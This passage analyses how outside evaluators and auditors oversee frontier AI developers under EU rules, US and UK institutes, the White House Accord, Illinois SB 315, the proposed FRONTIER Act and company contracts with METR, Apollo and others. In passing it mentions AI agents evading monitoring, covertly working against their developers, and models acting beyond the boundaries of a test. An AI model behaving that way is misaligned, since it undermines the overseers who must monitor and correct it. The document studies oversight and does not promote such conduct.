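Evaluators who work for the developer may do far more of the outside testing in Europe. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives external evaluators a role in this work. The code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed it by July 2026, according to Soares. X had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed.

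Under the code, the signatory developer engages the evaluator. Her work supports official oversight, but she acts for the company rather than the Commission, so she does not get the powers in Article 92. If the developer refuses to show her a log, the Commission can investigate the refusal, but she cannot invoke the Commission's right of access.

The AI Office is trying to make these evaluators more credible by setting standards for their skills and independence. In July it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The experts asked the AI Office to clarify parts of the system and suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, states that evaluators should know the relevant subject, have the skills to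 test for systemic risk, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

Financial independence is the hardest of these to achieve. A score could penalise a group that earns 80% of its income from one developer, which would give that developer a reason to choose another evaluator. But developers would still choose and pay their evaluators, unlike the factories under the new rules in the Gujarat trial. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop also made clear that these standards were not intended for the scientific panel or the experts the Commission appoints itself.

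In late November the AI Office turned its attention to evaluators who work inside a developer with access like its employees'. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for an online workshop in January 2027 asks how long these evaluators should stay, which internal models and logs they should see, and how to settle disputes over the scope of their work. It also asks whether they could publish what access a developer refused them, on what grounds and for how long a developer could delay a report, and how a report could show that something is missing. The AI Office had not yet taken a position on these questions, so developers and evaluators had to settle them in their contracts.

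## Official institutes and audit laws in the United States and the United Kingdom

The United States and the United Kingdom each have a government institute that tests AI models with help from some outside experts, but neither country's law gives such experts a standing role in overseeing frontier AI, as EU law does through its scientific panel. The US government also encourages developers to hire private auditors, and Illinois will require large developers to do so from 2028. A bill in Congress would make this a national requirement and license the organisations that examine the largest developers.

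| Arrangement | Role for outsiders | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Some join the state body's work, on its terms | Operating |
| White House Accord | Developers promise to work with a private auditor or evaluator | Signed, but not legally binding |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must hire a private auditor | Signed into law; audits begin in 2028 |
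| Federal FRONTIER Act | Large developers would have to hire a private auditor, and the largest also a licensed verifier | Bill |

### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards institute in the US Department of Commerce. Both governments announced these bodies in November 2023, under slightly different names, without passing a law to create them. Developers give the institutes access to models under voluntary agreements, and neither institute is a regulator. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system for the government to scrutinise frontier models before release, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also describes as voluntary.

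CAISI needs the developer's consent for access, so if the developer stops cooperating, both CAISI and any outsider working with it lose that access. Citizens on a Philippine audit team have a more secure position because the audited agency cannot send them away.

Outside experts can join this kind of work by secondment, by contract or through a consortium. A university may lend an institute a researcher, who then works under its instructions almost as an official would. Of the three routes, this probably brings her closest to the models, but it also leaves her least independent of the institute. A contractor keeps her own employer and does a defined task, such as writing a set of biology tests. A consortium brings in whole organisations. Members of the consortium that NIST launched in 2024 signed research agreements and worked mainly on shared methods and guidance, not on examining a particular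 developer.

In February 2025, Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, agreed to design tests jointly with CAISI's predecessor. Developers could have Scale run the tests and then choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale, which stood to benefit from the arrangement, argued that the government would otherwise need its own testing service, which would be expensive and unlikely to keep up with demand. Four months later Meta, a developer that Scale might test, bought 49% of the company. An official body that relies on a private partner needs a way to end the relationship if the partner develops a conflict of interest like this one.

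Still, the institutes can offer outsiders resources that private auditors cannot. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the federal government has classified intelligence and secure computing environments that no private company can replicate. For example, a biologist testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon might learn more if she can compare its answers with what intelligence agencies know. She would need a security clearance, which would give the government another way to choose who takes part.

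Neither institute's founding arrangements give outside experts a right to stay at a developer, see its records or publish a dissent. They get only the access that the institute has negotiated and agreed to share. They would also normally need the institute's permission to publish what they learned, and the institute may have promised the developer confidentiality. Publication depends heavily on the official body's willingness, as the red-teaming report that NIST never released shows. These institutes can be good places for outside experts to do research, but they offer little protection to those who find something that the developer and the government would both prefer to keep secret.

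### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the president's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They promised four layers of control:

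- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls and has problems fixed
- an outside auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls
- a committee of independent directors who receive the reports and make sure the company deals with any problems.

*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the accord as saying that each company will work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". That wording would cover the invented case quite well, because a monitoring system that leaves one cluster unmonitored for five weeks is not operating as intended. But the developer decides what the system is intended to do, so if the company had never planned to monitor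 that cluster, an auditor could report that everything worked.

Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord names no auditors, sets no detailed standards for their tests, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and imposes no penalties. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the gaps are plain from the accord's text.

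The administration filled in some dates on 3 December. According to CNA (2026), members of its AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX attending for xAI, and the White House announced a timetable:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
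| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

Somewhat oddly, the companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. The auditor could point out weak standards while the company can still change them. She would then be auditing standards she had helped to write, which is one of the conflicts of interest that Desai warns about.

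The timetable also clarifies the developer's role. The Accord refers to working with an auditor, while the December statement says that companies will "hire" one. Each company thus chooses and pays its auditor and sets the terms of the engagement, and its own directors decide whether it has kept its promise. The published terms give neither the government nor the public a right to see the auditor's report. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November and has linked those agreements to the Accord, so at least one company had begun before the deadline.

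The job of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is to coordinate policy, so it does not fill the gap. According to Crowell & Moring, its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other senior officials, including Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They are to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Outsiders may therefore be consulted on the report, but that would not give them a role in examining a developer.

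Ferguson's membership may matter more than the report. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, and that the FTC is investigating several leading developers for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that announced an independent audit and then hired an auditor with close ties to it might conceivably face a claim that it had deceived the public. That would be an indirect way to enforce the Accord, if the government chose to use it.

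The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating to slow the pace of AI. Having an official body run those meetings and invite outside experts would be legally safer and improve the standards.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of the law follows the pattern set by California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the audit as one of the main additions.

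The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers, from 1 January 2028, to publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's rules on frameworks. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

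The audit's scope is useful because the framework must cover risks from models that the company uses internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The rules also forbid materially false statements about how the company carries out its framework. In the hypothetical case, the developer says publicly that it monitors all agent activity. If the developer promised this monitoring in its framework, an Illinois auditor could treat both the gap in monitoring and the public statement as possible violations.

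The auditor's powers are more limited. She gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which should include the logs. The law does not mention interviews, although her job includes assessing whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority, which is hard to judge from documents alone. The developer can require her to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These are understandable precautions against theft, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a finding if the company challenged it months later.

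The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious corruption, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year, as factories could in Gujarat. The law requires "demonstrated competence" but does not assign an official to check it beforehand. Crowell & Moring mention new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which might help with this.

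The finished report goes to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why. Officials who ask to see the report are legally entitled only to a version with these redactions.

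The weakest part of the law is that the developer decides what to remove, and the officials who might object cannot routinely see what is missing. The law exempts unredacted audit reports from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to hold some, perhaps after an investigation. But officials would need a reason to investigate, and the developer might have removed the passage that would give them the best one.

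An auditor who disagrees with the developer can say so in her report, but a member of the audit team who disagrees with her colleagues has no such outlet. The report must list everyone involved in the audit, so it would name her without mentioning her objection. The law's internal reporting channel would not help an outside auditor, because it is based on the category of "covered employee", which includes only employees who deal with the risk of serious incidents.

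According to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty would be at most about 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. The harm to the company's reputation might be worse if the public learned of the violation.

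### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. The bill, H.R. 9925, was referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might be ready for a vote in December. On 25 November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as a proposal.

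The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of examination. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official in the Commerce Department.

| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal IVO assessment |
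|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered* | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Who hires the examiner | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| Main question | Did the developer comply with the rules on frameworks? | Did it follow its own framework? | Are its safeguards adequate? |
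| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same, unredacted and on request |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which passes on a redacted copy | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends the Under Secretary an unredacted one | The Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
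| Start | 1 January 2028 | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of the first suitable licence |

*All three apply only to developers that have trained a model, or begun training one, with more than 10^26 calculations.

Sending the IVO's report to the developer and officials at the same time is valuable because the developer cannot soften the text before officials see it. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do about the findings, and the IVO has seven more days to say whether that is enough. If the IVO later concludes that a reassuring report is no longer correct, it must file a new one within seven days.

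If a developer refuses to give an IVO the logs, the IVO can refer the refusal to the US attorney general, who can seek a court order and a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. The developer may impose security rules on the IVO, but they must be narrowly tailored to protect secrets, and the IVO's report must describe any material limits on its access.

Under the bill, an IVO that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one. An official would therefore keep the power to halt a model. The bill only calls for the Secretary to consider the referral, so if a warning had no effect, the IVO might never learn why.

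The federal bill would also cover more incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger California's reporting duty, which covers a narrow set of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. Illinois likewise counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The federal bill would count a loss of control even if no one is killed or injured, so a similar attack would probably qualify. The Under Secretary could then order an extra assessment without waiting for the next report.

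Developers would still redact the public version of an IVO's report. If the Under Secretary or an attorney general thought a developer had removed too much, the Under Secretary could read the full report in private and would have to rule within 30 days. The IVO could not start such a review, although it knows best what is missing. The bill has no provision for what would happen if the Under Secretary found a serious problem and did not disclose it. Reports held by the Under Secretary would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the IVO would have no express right to publish its own report.

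### Difficulties with the federal standard

An IVO would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An expert can estimate how often a monitoring system fails, but has no special authority to decide how many new medicines would justify a small chance of a deadly attack. That is a political judgement, and two honest IVOs could agree on every technical fact and still give opposite answers.

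The rules on licences also discourage an IVO from overlooking a weakness to please its client. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to carry out. This may also encourage an IVO to report every weakness it can imagine, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

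The bill protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. But because this immunity covers only claims arising from a catastrophe, it may not stop a developer from suing an IVO for revealing a secret. That is the more immediate worry for an expert thinking about speaking out.

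Under the bill, the largest developers might not have to hire an IVO until about September 2028. This date assumes that Congress enacts the bill at the end of December 2026, the Under Secretary takes the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the first IVO gets its licence three months later. Compliance audits would begin sooner, by the end of 2027.

Trahan's office also confirms that the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers, and names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. The federal compliance audit would start at about the same time as the Illinois one and has better rules on access to staff, so replacing the Illinois audit would not necessarily leave the public worse off. But other states could no longer try something stronger, such as assigning auditors at random.

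### The debate over licensed private auditors

Supporters of private auditing argue that it can start sooner than a new inspectorate. Private firms can also pay more than governments for scarce skills and hire specialists for a single job. The FRONTIER Act lets each applicant for a licence propose its own tests and methods, so several approaches could develop side by side. Mondaq similarly argues, about regulation generally, that a rulebook prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be out of date.

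The idea also has political advantages. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Broadband Breakfast that both large developers and safety advocates support third-party auditing. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, praises it in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte for focusing on a handful of companies and sparing smaller innovators. A large federal inspectorate would probably have less support.

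Licensing still requires a capable agency. Before issuing a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of an applicant's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable protection against catastrophe. Making that finding responsibly requires knowing a lot about how frontier models fail. A licensing office would therefore need experts nearly as good as those in an inspectorate, though fewer of them.

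The most familiar objection is that developers pay the IVOs that audit them. A licence sets a minimum standard, but developers can still choose the most lenient firm that meets it. The FRONTIER Act does not prevent a developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh report, although the Under Secretary's rules might. The bill requires regulations on conflicts of interest and funding, and a yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. Those reports would be useful, but the first might come out before any IVO had done enough work to be judged.

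A stronger remedy would be for the Under Secretary to assign and pay the IVOs, much as in the Gujarat trial. Private firms would still do the work, so this would keep most of the advantages of speed and skill. Developers would no longer choose their auditors, which may be why neither Illinois nor the federal bill proposes this.

The less familiar objection is that dissent may go unrecorded. An official body can record that its members disagreed, but under both the Illinois law and the federal bill, an audit firm settles its disagreements privately and one person signs the report. Suppose the expert in the invented case works for an IVO and thinks the five-week gap in monitoring is serious, but the partner in charge calls it minor and signs the report. The partner must certify that the report omits nothing material, and might sincerely believe this. The Under Secretary would receive a report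 that shows no disagreement, and the expert's confidentiality agreement would probably stop her from telling anyone else.

The FRONTIER Act calls for procedures to form expert panels, each dealing with one or more catastrophic risks, to advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. These panels are the closest the bill comes to giving outsiders a place in a state body. They could also hear from audit team members who disagreed with their firm's report, and read the disputed evidence under the same security rules. If a panel agreed with the dissenter, it could advise the Under Secretary to order a second assessment, which the bill already allows.

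## Contracts between AI companies and outside evaluators

Until audit laws like the one in Illinois take effect, outsiders can usually examine a frontier developer from within only if the company agrees. Anthropic and OpenAI both published terms for such agreements in autumn 2026. Anthropic's terms for METR are much more generous than OpenAI's, but both arrangements depend on the company's continuing consent.

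### Pilots and an investigation

Early outside testing involved much less access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for independent tests of unreleased models to GPT-4. METR did some early testing of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that nobody should call this an audit. METR did the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations, under a non-disclosure agreement.

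By 2026 evaluators had begun to examine how companies control the AI agents they use internally. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for its agents, and METR published an account in March. For a separate report covering February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence about the risk that agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one (METR, 2026). The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

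OpenAI then held its own three-week pilot, from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both were accompanied on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. They said they expected more openness in future.

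The investigation of the Hugging Face attack overlapped with this work. The researchers spent six days on site over three visits. According to Reuters, a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stayed only the two days originally planned, they would have had to write their report without the fuller set.

Even six days was short for the amount of material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the researchers admitting that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement was much worse than a person's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong. Evaluators with access to thousands of transcripts may therefore not have enough people to read them.

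METR and Redwood also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after hearing from OpenAI. They said that, apart from these edits and OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that when drafting, editing and redacting, they took into account a risk that developers would stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This unusually candid admission is some of the best evidence available that an evaluator's dependence on a developer's consent can affect a report even when nobody makes a threat.

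### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay committing his company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in full. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the training that produced them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

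Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is a sensible precaution if the period has a fixed limit.

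### The dispute over publication

The negotiations that followed were harder than the pledges suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators embedded at one company would take its methods to a rival. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone from being embedded at two developers at once. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators.

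Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was following its standard practice of redacting confidential information, not asking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

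OpenAI's distinction between rejecting a report and removing confidential information from it is real, but it may matter less than it appears, because nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a developer is confidential. A company that cannot reject a report but can remove any confidential fact from it may be able to remove the evidence for the report's conclusion. Reuters saw one existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. How much an evaluator can say under such a contract depends on how narrowly it defines "confidential" and on whether she can tell readers what is missing.

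### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During these talks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. According to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers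 in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI gave a different account. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that there had been a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter mentioned. In the statement carried by Financial Express in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever dismissing an employee for raising concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that many of its researchers already worked productively with such groups. In an earlier statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI accused the three of handling information "outside established company procedures".

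OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The company may have had good reasons that it cannot discuss without revealing more secrets or personal details. But employees who think a colleague may have lost his job for talking to an evaluator have a reason to say less, whatever OpenAI intended. The researchers said their former colleagues had already become afraid to speak freely. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, with a way to check doubtful cases beforehand, would have protected the company's secrets and made it harder for either side to dispute the limits later.

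### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

Reuters reports that three kinds of information remain off limits to METR: customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (how the company builds its models). Withholding architecture is harder to justify than withholding the other two, because a model's design can affect how well anyone can monitor it. For instance, a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning in a form people cannot read could weaken a safeguard that depends on reading it. METR might notice that the safeguard had weakened without being allowed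 to examine the design responsible.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the same three kinds of information. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the withheld information. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot at OpenAI, in which the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions at all. Ideally, an official audit body would guarantee the right to object publicly to a redaction, and this arrangement comes close to that.

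Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. This helps an evaluator a lot, because employees do not have to wonder each time whether they may talk. But it does not oblige anyone to talk, and a manager's attitude may influence an engineer more than a general announcement.

METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

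- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
- The third tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face.

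Starting new evaluators on the lowest tier lets Anthropic see whether they can keep information confidential before it shows them more. But Anthropic also decides who moves up, so a new evaluator who hopes for better access has a reason to make her first report favorable. Anthropic can also block publication of an unfavorable report. The company could reduce this pressure by publishing its criteria for promotion and asking someone else to apply them.

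### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It calls the agreements pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Assessors get some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Each assessor's access depends on its task, according to the terms quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

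| Assessor | Task | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run, within which METR sets its own priorities; a second assessment, on monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
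| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a further eight or so planned for early 2027; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

(In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards.)

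Apollo's assessment is large compared with earlier ones. If its six people work full time for four months, they will spend roughly 500 person-days on it, compared with 18 for the three researchers who visited OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

The agreements still give evaluators much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, which staff use to message one another. Apollo may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to others.

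According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property. The intellectual property exception could cover most of what a frontier developer knows.

The tasks are also narrower than the one Amodei described. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo will test four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not encourage them to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These are important questions, and testing stated claims makes it easier to judge whether the company was right, but a company could pass all four tests while its managers ignored warnings.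 Transluce's planned second assessment would go a little further, since it should include information on how test results affect release decisions.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. The main readers of its findings will be OpenAI researchers, who will use them to improve models, so Goodfire resembles a specialist contractor more than an examiner. Its relationship with OpenAI also shows how closely a developer and an assessor can become connected. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Refusing the money is evidence of independence, but readers of Goodfire's findings should know that OpenAI was reportedly interested in buying it.

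### Attestation

OpenAI's rule on staff conversations deserves a closer look because it affects what Apollo can publish about company practice. It works like this:

1. An employee tells Apollo something that is not in the documents.
2. Apollo cannot publish information based on the conversation unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation.
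3. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

There is a fair case for the rule. Employees can be mistaken, especially about other teams' work, and an engineer may speak more freely if a careless remark will not appear in a report as established fact. The third step is also valuable because readers at least learn that OpenAI would not confirm something.

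Asking for an attestation could expose the source. In the invented case, only two engineers know about the gap in monitoring, so if the expert asks the company to confirm it, managers may quickly work out who told her. She could look for the gap in the logs first to avoid mentioning the conversation, but she would need access to the right logs. An adjudicator agreed on by both sides could check the engineer's statement against company records without naming him.

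### Arrangements at other developers

Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google and Meta have opened some internal systems, giving METR non-public evidence and access to internal models for its report on early 2026. METR's *Featured Research* also lists xAI among the companies that have given METR access to their models and free use of them. These arrangements gave METR valuable evidence, but taking part in one report does not give an evaluator a lasting role inside a company.

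For the report on early 2026, the same evaluator questioned four companies about the same period, so readers could compare them. The later agreements do not allow this comparison. Under separate contracts with different scopes, a developer that lets evaluators see more may look worse than one that hides its problems.

### What the evaluators had asked for

In September, evaluators set out their minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation, according to Reuters.

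METR made a more detailed proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced their agreement. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, evaluators would ideally have access to code, including training code, and infrastructure at a level comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. METR also proposed a broad survey of the ways a developer's models misbehave.

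Anthropic's agreement with METR meets much of this. METR has access close to an employee's, publishes its own conclusions and can contest redactions. The main exception to its access is information about model architecture, which an employee studying similar questions might well need.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the scope of its agreement with METR is "less expansive" than METR's proposal, because the first phase covers only one training run, the largest. That choice is reasonable if the aim is to learn about the most capable models, but METR could do excellent work and still learn little about agents trained in other runs. METR can at least set its own priorities within the chosen run, which is better than checking a list of tests that OpenAI has already passed.

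The three dismissed researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalls that shortly before he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate when Altman had already promised access like an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Altman's pledge did not mention a pilot, so critics are entitled to ask when the fuller access will start, even though a pilot may well be the right way to begin.

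Neither company's published terms fully provide the protection from retaliation demanded in the letter. Even with a clause against ending the work over an unwelcome finding, a developer could quietly decline to renew the contract.

### Why the developers set limits

Developers have reasons for these limits besides avoiding embarrassment. They worry that their methods will leak to rivals, and this worry is more pressing now that METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. One solution is to bar any one person from working at both companies at once. Extending that rule to whole organisations would force METR to choose between them, which would hurt the field because so few groups can do this work.

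Evaluators can also suffer security failures. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The same month, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test. A company could reasonably conclude that outside evaluators should use its devices and follow its security rules.

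These dangers justify some limits much better than others. Keeping laptops on the premises makes theft harder and barely hinders the evaluator. Letting the company choose whom she may interview hinders her a great deal and makes theft only slightly harder, since an approved employee may know just as many secrets as anyone else. Forbidding her to disclose that a redaction exists hardly protects a secret, unless mentioning the redaction would tell an attacker where to look.

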